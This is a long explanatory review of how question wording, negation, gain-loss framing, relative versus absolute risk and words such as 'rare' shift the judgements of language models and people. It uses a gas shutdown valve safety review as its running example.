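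Suppose the evidence leaves a model evenly divided about whether the valve is safe, but a lean towards "no" makes it give that answer 60% of the time to either question. It will then judge the valve unsafe 60% of the time if the engineer asks "Is it safe?", but only 40% of the time if the engineer asks "Is it unsafe?", even though it may have weighed the evidence identically in both cases. An engineer who wants a cautious reviewer therefore has to know whether that particular model leans towards "yes" or "no".

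A question can also assume its answer. "What makes this valve unsafe?" assumes that the valve is unsafe, and a model may reason from that assumption without checking it. *FramingQA* (2026) tests models on questions that name either the correct answer or a wrong one, and reports that they give inconsistent answers about the same fact when the question changes.

*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study of question wording for a reviewer that reads documents. The researchers wrote 6,614 pairs of questions about medical treatments, such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?", and gave eight models each question with summaries of the relevant clinical trials. A separate model judged whether each answer implied that, in the trials, a health outcome was higher with the treatment than without it, lower, the same or uncertain. Both questions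 in a pair came with the same summaries, so this conclusion should not have changed between them.

In Yun and colleagues' study, two answers to the same positive question agreed on the direction of the evidence 76.2% of the time, while answers to a positive and a negative question agreed 72.0% of the time. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is statistically clear but much smaller than the gap of about 27 points between Zhang and colleagues' two rates of disagreement. One possible reason is that Yun and colleagues asked for a conclusion about what trials had found, while Zhang and colleagues asked for advice based on a single probability. A model may depend less on the wording when it has actual results to read. The comparison is uncertain because the measures differ and Yun and colleagues' baseline was noisy. Some of the disagreement between answers to the same question may have come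 from the model that classified them.

The gap was wider in longer conversations, where agreement fell from 78.4% between two positive conversations to 70.7% between a positive and a negative one. In those conversations, the user also mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, then asked the model to confirm that the treatment was safe or dangerous. Because these later turns added claims and social pressure, the wording of the question alone can't explain the wider gap. Replacing technical terms with plain language did not significantly change the framing effect.

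### Questions that contain "not"

An engineer could also ask a model whether it agrees that the valve should not enter service. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested how 23 models handle such negative proposals in 14 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman could rob a business to pay for surgery that might save his daughter from a permanent disability. Each time, a model read one of four proposals and had to agree or disagree. Elkins and Chun ran each combination 30 times and collected 39,975 valid decisions. They counted agreeing that the man should rob the business, or disagreeing that he should not, as endorsing the robbery. The table gives the average endorsement rate across all 14 dilemmas.

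| Proposal | Small open-source models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 29% | 25% | 31% |
| They should not do it | 80% | 40% | 27% |
| They should pursue the goal even if it requires the action | 46% | 34% | 34% |
| They should not pursue the goal if it requires the action | 97% | 61% | 49% |

For each model and dilemma, Elkins and Chun measured the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates across the four proposals. The gap averaged 52 percentage points overall, 81 for the open-source models and 36 for each group of commercial models. Commercial models varied widely, with gaps of zero for Gemini 3 Flash, 20 for GPT-5.1 and 71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Elkins and Chun attribute the commercial models' smaller average gap to their developers' investment in alignment (training models to behave as intended). But every open-source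 model in the audit was small, with roughly 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the comparison cannot cleanly separate the effect of alignment from that of size.

The audit probably overstates how often models contradict themselves. Someone who is undecided, or who thinks an action is permissible but not required, can consistently reject both "they should" and "they should not", and the models had no "uncertain" option. The fourth proposal is especially hard to interpret, because a model that rejects the statement that a father should not save his daughter does not necessarily approve of robbery. The cleanest comparison is between the first two rows, where adding "not" raised endorsement by 51 points among the small models and 15 among the US commercial ones, and lowered it by 4 among the Chinese ones. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages, so individual models may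 have been less consistent than the commercial figures suggest.

Elkins and Chun suggest that the small models respond to "rob the store" and overlook the "not". The small models disagreed with "they should" 71% of the time and with "they should not" 80% of the time, which fits that explanation because a model that ignored the "not" would disagree equally often with both. However, a general tendency to disagree would produce much the same pattern. A proposal that the valve "should stay out of service" could help distinguish the two explanations, because it is negative about the valve but has no "not" to overlook. If a model disagreed with both that and "should enter service", a general tendency to disagree would be the better explanation.

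### Pass rates of 99% and above

Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoided probabilities close to 0% or 100%, where most safety equipment operates. The highest success probability in their benchmark is 80%, and a valve that failed the other 20% of the time would be useless on most gas lines.

The trend in the benchmark suggests that framing might hardly matter at a 99.6% pass rate. A straight line through the four average risk shifts reaches zero at a success probability of about 92%. The shift plausibly shrinks because the loss wording states the chance of the bad outcome, which falls from 80% at a 20% chance of success to 0.4% at a 99.6% pass rate. If models respond mainly to the size of that number, 0.4% may look reassuringly small, and the failure wording could have no effect or even make the valve look better.

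The trend is misleading if the effect depends on how close the evidence is to the acceptable limit. An 80% chance of success is good for many personal decisions, but a 99.6% pass rate is poor for a plant that can tolerate only one failure in 1,000 demands. The consequences also differ. The benchmark's loss wording referred only to a good outcome not happening, whereas "failed" in a report on a shutdown valve refers to an event that could kill someone. A model may give that word more weight.

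High pass rates also make unequal products look alike, a problem that mostly doesn't arise in the middle of the scale. Valves with pass rates of 99.6% and 99.8% seem almost the same, although one fails twice as often as the other. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models that all exceeded 99.9% accuracy and found that their estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. A model judge comparing two valves could overlook such a difference when it reads pass rates but notice it when it reads failure rates, in which case the failure wording would lead to the better judgement.

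The benchmark's results would apply to the valve only if the effect depended on the margin between the evidence and the requirement, not on the percentage itself. The effect would also have to persist when the prompt states the requirement and the number of trials, which Zhang and colleagues' prompts do not. Researchers could test both conditions with two reports, one describing 40 failures in 200 trials of a component whose failure rate must not exceed 10%, and the other describing 40 failures in 10,000 trials with a limit of 0.2%. A component exactly at its limit would fail 20 times on average in either case, so both reports show twice the permitted failures and neither supports a "yes". The researchers would word each report once in terms of passes and once in terms of failures, always giving the total number of trials. If the wording changed the verdicts about equally often for both reports,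 the benchmark would be a reasonable guide to pass rates above 99%. If it changed them only for the first, the benchmark's results would not apply to equipment that rarely fails.

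## Choices between a certain outcome and a gamble

Suppose that a gas network would kill six people over the next 20 years if it had no shutdown system. The old system is certain to prevent two of those deaths. A new system has a one-in-three chance of preventing all six and a two-in-three chance of preventing none. The company could also describe the same choice in terms of deaths. Four people will die if it keeps the old system, while the new one offers a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all six do. Both systems leave four deaths on average, so the average number of deaths gives no reason to prefer either one.

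This is risky-choice framing, with the same structure as the disease problem. Engineers never know a future toll so exactly, but they often have to choose between a familiar system with known faults and a replacement that might not work.

In prospect theory, a value function gives the weight of each outcome x, measured from the reference point:

- v(x) = x^σ for gains
- v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for losses

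The exponent σ is normally below 1, and the multiplier λ measures loss aversion, which is how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain. With σ at 0.5, the value of a gain is its square root, and the gas network example gives the same result as the disease problem. The old system looks better when the company describes the outcomes as lives saved, and the new one looks better when it describes them as deaths.

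In the version about deaths, the loss-aversion coefficient λ multiplies the value of both options and cancels out, so loss aversion does not contribute to this reversal. A model could therefore show a strong framing effect without being loss averse.

### Six models with and without extra information

Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models on four choices like this one. The choices involved an outbreak threatening 600 people, a storm threatening 600 units of municipal equipment, a wildfire threatening 600 hectares of forest, and an organization that stood to lose a $600,000 reserve fund. In each, the safe option saved a third for certain, and the risky option saved either everything or nothing. In some runs, the models could first open at most two, three or four of seven cards with information such as cost, timing and reliability. The researchers collected 11,519 decisions, including some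 on paraphrased versions of the choices.

The table gives the framing gap, which is the percentage of safe choices under the gain wording minus the percentage under the loss wording. It leaves out the paraphrases so that each topic counts equally under both wordings.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
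| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, every model chose the safe option much less often when the scenario described losses rather than gains. Llama 4 Maverick chose it 84% of the time under the gain wording and 5% under the loss wording. Each model's gap between the two wordings also depended on the exact phrasing. Across the original text and two paraphrases, the gap varied by 7 percentage points in the most consistent model and by 50 in the least consistent.

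The cards seem to have helped most of the models, but there are three other possible reasons for the smaller gaps. First, the prompt format differed, because models without cards answered immediately, while models with cards first chose what to read and then answered in a second turn. Second, the cards favoured the safe option. In the storm scenario, for example, one card described "cascading outages" if the risky option failed, but only disruption in the repair zones under the safe one. A model that leaned towards the gamble under the loss wording would therefore have read mostly reasons against it. Third, the "Benefits" card described what each option would keep and the "Worst case" card described what it would lose, so a model that opened both saw both wordings.

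The comparison between two and four cards is cleaner because the format was the same at every limit in that range. From two cards to four, the gap fell by 7 to 13 points in four models but rose by 8 points in Qwen3 235B and 30 in GPT-4o-mini. The cards' tendency to favour the safe option can't explain the increases. Under the loss wording, GPT-4o-mini chose the safe option 60% of the time with two cards and 34% with four, even though most of what it read counted against the gamble.

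The storm scenario is the closest to engineering. When the models could open cards and the text described equipment as saved, each model chose the safe option in at least 87 of 90 runs. When the text described the same equipment as lost, GPT-4.1 still chose it in 89 runs and GPT-4o in 87, but GPT-4o-mini chose it in only 53 and Llama 4 Maverick in 46. Almost all of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak scenario, in the version that said 400 people "will die for certain". The two models may have recognized the famous disease problem or responded to the mention of deaths. A response to the mention of deaths would matter more for safety reviews, which often have to discuss them.

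Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students, who could open up to four cards before each choice. After opening no cards or one, the students chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. After two or three cards the figures were 66% and 70%, and after four they were 67% and 61%. The gap between gain and loss scenarios was smaller after two or more cards, but the design does not isolate the effect of reading more. The gain scenarios were always the outbreak and the fund, and always came first, so the topic and the order changed along with the wording. The students also decided how much to read, and those who opened more cards may have been more careful to begin with.

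### Reasoning models and expected value

None of these six models reasoned at length before answering. Ge and colleagues compared reasoning models with conversational ones and found a sharp difference. Their 20 models included six intermediate training versions of one open family, and 360 people in the United States answered the same kinds of question. The researchers built every question from three pairs of options:

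| Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

An option's expected value is its payoff multiplied by its probability. Ge and colleagues compared each model's choices with those of an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the higher expected value. Among the leading commercial and open models, the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with this agent, while conversational models had correlations below 0.5. Changing the order of the options or switching between gains and losses hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones.

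This experiment uses "framing" in an unusual sense, because the loss version changed the outcomes. An 80% chance of winning 5,000 became an 80% chance of losing 5,000. A true reframing keeps the outcomes the same. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 work. People who had received $1,000 could take another $500 for certain or a 50% chance of another $1,000. People who had received $2,000 could give up $500 for certain or take a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both cases the certain option leaves $1,500, and the gamble leaves either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people chose the certain option in the first case and the gamble in the second.

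Because Ge and colleagues reversed the payoffs, a model scores well on their measure of frame consistency by switching options between the two versions. An agent that maximizes expected value would get a perfect score by gambling to win 5,000 and accepting a certain loss of 3,500. But a person who took the certain gain and gambled on the loss, as prospect theory predicts, would also get a perfect score. People were less sensitive to framing than conversational models on this measure, but they may still have had the bias seen in the disease problem. A model could also score badly for a reason unrelated to gains and losses, such as always choosing whichever option came first.

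The close match with expected value is better evidence that the reasoning models would resist a true reframing, because a model that calculates the averages correctly will get the same figures from either description. However, the calculation helps only if one option has a better average. In the gas network example, the expected number of deaths is four for both systems, so the model still has to choose on some other basis. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* suggests what that basis often is.

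When a gamble and a certain payoff had equal expected values, most of the nine models in that 2026 paper took the gamble in 11% to 38% of trials. Wording could still strengthen or weaken a preference for the certain payoff, but neither Ge and colleagues nor Chandramouli and Gernand tested reasoning models on options with equal expected values.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with a record of 20 or 100 past payoffs, which is more like a test log than a summary of one. With these records, conversational models moved much further from maximizing expected value. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more, and most of the smaller open reasoning models changed a great deal. Some of this shift could be reasonable, since a short record is weaker evidence than a stated probability. For example, an outcome with a 10% chance has about a 12% chance of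 never appearing in 20 trials. Still, a model that handles "0.4% failed" well may do less well with the raw log of 1,000 valve trials.

### Why reasoning models still changed their advice

Zhang and colleagues found, less reassuringly, that the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed their recommendation in about a third of cases when the prompt gave the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so differences between models can't fully explain why the results differ.

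The settings are also unlikely to explain the difference. The two models were more consistent in Ge and colleagues' study, even though it used temperature 1 and Zhang and colleagues used temperature 0, which should make answers steadier. Ge and colleagues also set a shorter output limit, 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words) compared with 1,500 for these two models in Zhang and colleagues' study. If a short limit had disrupted the models' reasoning, they should have been less consistent in Ge and colleagues' study. The exact prompt may matter more, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was much steadier with Zhang and colleagues' conversational prompts.

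A more convincing explanation is that Ge and colleagues' questions contained everything needed to calculate an answer. Zhang and colleagues' startup example gives the chance of "a positive financial outcome" but not the size of the profit or the loss, so a model cannot calculate whether the investment is worthwhile, however long it reasons. It has to assume the missing amounts, and a sentence about failure may lead it to assume a larger loss.

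The available answers also differed. Ge and colleagues made the models choose A or B, while Zhang and colleagues allowed "uncertain", and nearly all the changes they found involved that answer. Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, but a forced choice might have produced more of them. If it had to choose, a model that moved from "uncertain" to "no" might have answered "no" both times or moved from "yes" to "no".

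A forced choice can hide a framing effect. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave the classic gain-loss problem to Jev, a model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text. The loss wording raised the probability that Jev assigned to the gamble by an average of 34 percentage points. Jev's choices barely changed because the certain option usually remained just ahead. It chose that option in 100% of responses under the gain wording and 97% under the loss wording. If the gamble had been more attractive, the same shift could have changed the decision.

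Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one reasoning model several versions of the gas network decision. Some versions would state the number of deaths under each outcome, and others would say only that the new system might "work" or "fail". Half of each set would let the model answer "uncertain". They could also raise the new system's chance of success from one in three to 40%, which lowers its expected deaths from 4 to 3.6, so the two options are no longer tied. If wording affected the model's choice only when the numbers were missing or the options were tied, the ability to calculate would explain the reasoning models' consistency.

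Safety reviews include both questions that can be answered by calculation and questions that require a value judgement. A reviewer can calculate whether 4 failures in 1,000 trials are compatible with a limit of 1 in 1,000, and a reasoning model may well resist framing on such a question. It is harder to decide whether to replace a system that has known faults with an unproven one, because the company may not have decided how to weigh possible deaths against cost, delay or a small chance of disaster. Zhang and colleagues' results are the better warning about framing effects in that decision.

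### Whether models reproduce human biases

Early tests suggested that language models inherit human biases. According to *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3, a model from 2020, showed framing effects, anchoring and signs of loss aversion. That finding is now mainly of historical interest, and results from later studies are more mixed.

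Framing often shifts language models' choices in the same direction as people's. People usually become more willing to gamble under the loss wording, and so did all six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested. Jev did the same on the classic problem. But when Imperatrice and colleagues gave it an adapted version, the loss wording lowered the probability of it choosing the gamble by about 11 points, so its response to the classic problem was a poor predictor of its response to the new one.

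The models resemble people less in the size of the effect. Without cards, all six models had gaps larger than the roughly 24-point gap DeKay found among American adults with the usual incomplete wording, and four exceeded the 50-point gap in the original disease problem. These comparisons are rough because the scenarios differed and the percentages measure different things. For people, the percentage is the share of individuals who chose an option, whereas for a model it is how often one system chose that option, so even a modest preference in a model can produce a figure close to 0% or 100%.

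Loss aversion, by contrast, is weaker in models. People typically have a λ of around 2, so they want a chance of winning about $200 before accepting an equal chance of losing $100. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* reports values from 0.88 to 1.59 across models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that the reasoning versions of Qwen3 have a λ of about 1, which means no loss aversion. Since λ cancels out of choices like the gas network one, these results are compatible with the large framing gaps in other models.

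Models and people can also choose similarly on average but follow different patterns across questions. Across all of Ge and colleagues' questions, the highest correlation between a leading model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in people's choices. Reasoning models resembled people even less, partly because Ge and colleagues picked questions on which people tend to depart from expected value. Any model that maximized expected value was therefore bound to choose differently from people.

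Models can also make mistakes unlike those people make. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) tested seven models ten times on each of 12 reasoning problems. Most of the wrong answers differed from typical human errors. GPT-3.5 made the typical human error in 22% of its responses and some other error in 44%. The same model often gave different answers to the same problem. None of the problems tested framing, and the models are now old. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) used a similar method to test ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models did better than people on a problem of formal deduction but made human-like errors on problems that prompt mental shortcuts, and the results varied with the language.

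Bini and colleagues offer a possible explanation for some of these differences. They separated questions about beliefs, which have a correct answer, from questions about preferences, where they judged answers by whether they fitted a consistent theory of choice. Larger and newer models did better on beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. Larger and newer models did worse on preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions, while the older Claude 2 did so for only one. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the trend may not have continued. If it has, a newer model could estimate more accurately how often the valve fails without being more consistent in deciding whether that failure rate is acceptable.

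### Where the biases come from

A bias in a language model could come from either pretraining or fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, many of which contain human judgements. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on selected examples, such as instructions with good answers.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping the fine-tuning data of two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times each with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases, including framing and anchoring. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that pretraining influences these biases more.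 The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

The models grouped more clearly by pretraining than by instruction data, but both groupings were weak. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Fine-tuning also had some influence. An earlier study by Itzhak and others found that it often strengthened biases, and in the 2025 experiment some biases were near zero with one random seed and much larger with another.

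Ge and colleagues compared conversational and reasoning versions of open models from the same families, such as Qwen3-30B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, and found that the reasoning versions came much closer to maximizing expected value. They attribute the difference to training in mathematical reasoning, which points to an effect of fine-tuning. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because Itzhak and colleagues swapped one set of ordinary instructions for another and tested no reasoning models. Ge and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the training itself and how much from the longer working that a reasoning model does before it answers.

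Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more like people's, but Ge and colleagues' results give this little support. When they tested the Olmo 3 models after successive stages of fine-tuning, the stage that trains a model to favour preferred answers had no systematic effect. The conversational and reasoning versions already differed after the first stage, in which models learn to imitate example answers. The developers built the conversational 7B version from an early reasoning version, but it still behaved like a conversational model. Later training can apparently undo the consistency that reasoning training provides. A company that tests one version of a model for framing effects should therefore repeat the tests before switching to another, even if both had the same pretraining.

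## Relative risk, absolute risk and words for probability

Suppliers often promote a product by comparing it with the one it replaces. Suppose the old shutdown valve failed 8 times in 1,000 trials, and the new one failed 4 times in 1,000 under the same conditions. If p₁ is the old failure rate of 0.8% and p₂ is the new rate of 0.4%, the supplier can choose among these measures:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
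|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | p₂ / p₁ | 0.5 |
| Relative risk reduction | 1 − p₂ / p₁ | 50% |
| Absolute risk reduction | p₁ − p₂ | 0.4 percentage points |
| Number needed to treat | 1 / (p₁ − p₂) | 250 |
| Ratio of success rates | (1 − p₂) / (1 − p₁) | 1.004 |

The number needed to treat comes from medicine, where it means how many patients must receive a treatment for one of them to benefit. Here it is 250, because using the new valve instead of the old one for 250 demands avoids one failure on average. Every row is accurate, but "halves the failure rate" sounds far more impressive than a success rate 1.004 times as high.

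The new valve may not be better. If the two valves were equally reliable, each of the 12 failures would be equally likely to come from either one, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4, in either direction, would be about 0.39. The 95% interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.11 to 1.87, so the new valve could be much more reliable than the old one or nearly twice as likely to fail. If the old valve had failed 80 times and the new one 40 times, in 10,000 trials each, the supplier would report the same 50% reduction, but equally reliable valves would produce a split that uneven less than once in 1,000 times.

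Neither measure alone shows whether the system meets the target of one failure in 1,000 demands. A 50% reduction from 0.8% leaves a failure rate four times the target, while the same reduction from 0.1% would leave a rate well within it. An absolute reduction of 0.4 percentage points could be a fall from 0.8% to 0.4% or from 5.4% to 5%. A reviewer who has both figures can recover the failure rates, because dividing the absolute reduction by the relative reduction gives the old rate (0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8). In an example from *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, breast screening lowers the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%, or one death per 1,000 women, so the risk without screening must be 4 in 1,000. But neither figure gives the number of trials, so the reviewer still can't tell how far to trust the rates.

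### Counting failures or successes

The relative risk depends on which outcome the writer counts. Shannin and Brumback (2021) show in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* that this choice can change which of two groups seems more affected. In their example, an exposure raises the risk of an outcome from 70% to 90% in men and from 20% to 30% in women. The risk becomes 1.29 times as high for men and 1.5 times as high for women, so women seem more affected. But the chance of avoiding the outcome falls to a third of what it was for men and only to seven eighths for women, so by this measure men seem more affected. When Shannin and Brumback drew the four risks at random between 0 and 1, the two ways of counting gave opposite results one time in six.

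A company that can afford only one redesign could run into the same problem. Suppose it can cut either the valve's failure rate from 0.8% to 0.4% or a pressure sensor's from 10% to 6%. The valve's failure rate falls by more in relative terms, 50% compared with 40%, but the sensor's success rate rises by 4.4%, compared with only 0.4% for the valve. The absolute change is 4 percentage points for the sensor and 0.4 for the valve, whether the company counts failures or successes. A model that ranked the two projects by relative change could therefore reverse its advice when given success rates instead of failure rates, even if its arithmetic was correct and it had no bias in how it reads "failed" and "passed".

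Relative risk is still useful for predicting what happens when the baseline changes. In *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2022) develop an argument that the biostatistician Mindel Sheps made in 1958. She recommended counting bad outcomes for a treatment that prevents them. Such a treatment can only help people who would otherwise have had the bad outcome, so it may prevent a similar share of cases in high-risk and low-risk groups. Suppose the old valve fails 3% of the time in wet gas. If the redesign removes half of all failures there too, the new valve will fail 1.5% of the time. Subtracting the 0.4-percentage-point reduction seen in the original trials would instead predict 2.6%.

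The argument depends on two strong assumptions. The redesign must never cause a failure the old valve would have avoided, and whatever raises the baseline must not affect how well the redesign works. Both could fail if wet gas corrodes a new part. For changes that add a risk, Sheps preferred the ratio of success rates, because a new fault matters only when the valve would otherwise have worked.

### Relative figures without a baseline

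A supplier who reports only that a new valve "halves the failure rate" leaves out the baseline, and a pass rate reported alone leaves out the number of trials. If a model's answer changes from "no" when given the full counts to "uncertain" when given only the percentage, this does not show a framing effect, because the two prompts contain different information. A matched pair of prompts would both include the counts for both valves and differ only in the summary, for example "half as many failures" in one and "0.4 percentage points fewer failures" in the other.

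Medical papers often omit baseline risks. In a survey of 222 papers cited by Shannin and Brumback, 68% gave no underlying risks in the abstract and 35% gave none anywhere. Readers then have to supply a baseline themselves. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they do this, using a BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers read that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, and others that it lowered the risk from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100.

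Among 189 people who had seen only the relative figure, the median estimates of the two risks were 17 and 9 in 100, which is very accurate. Individual estimates were much worse, with a median error of 11 points for the higher risk and 6 for the lower one. Among people who had read the absolute figures, the median error was zero for both. This second group only had to remember the numbers, so the comparison shows how much accuracy is lost when the numbers are left out, not a difference in reasoning ability. Readers rated the absolute version as no less interesting and no harder to understand.

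A safety reviewer who has to guess the old valve's failure rate is in a similar position to one of those readers, and can't rely on a crowd's errors to cancel out. The reviewer may also have less information than the readers, since most people have some idea how common memory problems are.

### Doctors and patients

Professional training does not seem to protect people from these effects. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* describes a postal survey of every doctor in Geneva and 1,121 recently hospitalized patients, with response rates of 56% and 65%. Each respondent read one of four descriptions of a trial comparing a new drug with an old one. The table shows how many rated the new drug as more effective.

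| Description of the trial | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| 96% survived with the new drug and 94% with the old | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| 4% died with the new drug and 6% with the old | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| The new drug reduced mortality by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three | 69.8% | 71.2% |

The first two descriptions are equivalent, so the gap of about 16 points between them is a framing effect. The effect favoured the wording about deaths, perhaps because 4 and 6 look further apart than 96 and 94. A supplier comparing two valves might therefore gain from reporting failures, even though doing so usually makes a single product look worse.

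The third description omits the baseline, so it is harder to call the high ratings a mistake. But respondents who saw all three figures answered much like those who saw only the death rates. Many of those impressed by "a third" would probably have been less impressed if they had known it meant two deaths in 100.

People who receive a baseline don't always use it correctly. Farmer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when they read its relative benefit, compared with 15% when they read its absolute benefit. When patients received both the baseline and the relative change, only 28% correctly identified the absolute benefit. Engineers may do better because they work with failure rates regularly, but the Geneva researchers expected the same of doctors and did not find it.

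### Percentages, "1 in x" and ignored denominators

The same failure rate can look larger or smaller depending on its format. According to the review *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" as less risky than "10 in 200". The second difference is an example of denominator neglect, in which readers focus on the numerator of a ratio and give too little weight to the denominator. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) gives the example of believing that 9/11 is smaller than 10/13, although 9/11 is about 82% and 10/13 is about 77%.

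The "1 in x" format can cause a different mistake. Only the bottom number changes, so some readers judge the risk by that number and think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. In this format, the old valve fails 1 time in 125 and the new one 1 time in 250, so a careless reader could conclude that the new valve is worse. Guidance listed in *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* recommends percentages or "N in 100" and advises against both "1 in N" and the number needed to treat. For risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals, Schneider and colleagues suggest that frequencies may be more useful. The valves' failure rates would then be written as "8 in 1,000" and "4 in 1,000".

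Readers of a test report may not know whether a frequency is a rate or an actual count. The rates 4 in 1,000 and 40 in 10,000 are identical, but if the figures are counts, the second is much stronger evidence against the valve. A reviewer who reacts more strongly to "40 in 10,000" could therefore be neglecting the denominator or taking the larger sample into account.

### The lack of direct tests on language models

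Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether language models judge the same improvement differently when it is stated in relative rather than absolute terms. Direct comparisons of counts with percentages also seem to be missing. The nearest evidence is the attribute-framing benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, but it gives little indication of how models would respond to a phrase such as "halves the failure rate".

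An older result suggests that a model's skill with base rates is a poor guide to its sensitivity to wording. In Wang and Redelmeier's experiment, GPT-4's recommendation of lung surgery depended heavily on whether it read survival or mortality figures. Yet Petrova reports that in the same experiment GPT-4 calculated the probability of disease after a screening test with 94% accuracy when the disease was common and 93% when it was rare. Human clinicians often fail at this task because they ignore how common the disease is. Current models can work out that a fall from 0.8% to 0.4% is both a 50% reduction and a 0.4-point reduction, but no one has tested whether they do so when an engineer asks only for a verdict.

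If a prompt gives a relative reduction and no baseline, the absolute reduction can't be calculated. If a model still gives a "yes" or "no", its output must be based on an assumed failure rate for the old valve, much as the BBC's readers assumed a rate of cognitive impairment.

### How models interpret "rare"

Writers also replace numbers with words. The European Commission defines several of these words for the side effects of medicines. A "rare" side effect, for example, affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people. Patients usually imagine much higher figures. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomized trials and found that verbal descriptions led people to overestimate the risk of side effects. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, in which the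 average estimate of the risk was 18% when a side effect was called "rare" and 2.1% when the equivalent number was given.

*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, JAMA Network Open, 2025) tested whether language models make the same mistake. In March 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what ten such terms meant. When given only a patient's question, the models often answered without a number. The share of such answers ranged from 31% for Claude to 93.5% for ChatGPT, and it rose when the condition was severe or the question sounded anxious. The researchers then instructed the models to give a single probability. The table shows the results for mild conditions and calm questions, alongside averages from earlier studies of people.

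| Word | European Commission | People | Four models, average | Lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 1.6% to 6.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5% to 15.0% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5% to 65.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% | 41.8% to 80.0% |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models were closer to lay readers than to the official definitions. The models' average for "rare" was 42 times the official maximum. But Claude's 16.5% for "common" was much nearer to the official limit of 10% than to the human average of 58.7%. For 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word, the answer also changed significantly with the severity of the condition or the tone of the question.

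### Words in a safety report

On the European Commission's scale, the new valve's 0.4% failure rate is "uncommon", and the target of 0.1% is the upper limit of "rare". If a supplier uses "rare" in the official sense, the word implies that the valve meets the target, and a model that interprets it as 4.2% would wrongly reject the valve. If the supplier uses "rare" loosely for a rate of 0.4%, a model that applies the official definition would wrongly accept the valve. Some engineering standards define their own terms for probability, but a model can apply those definitions reliably only if it can identify the standard the writer followed.

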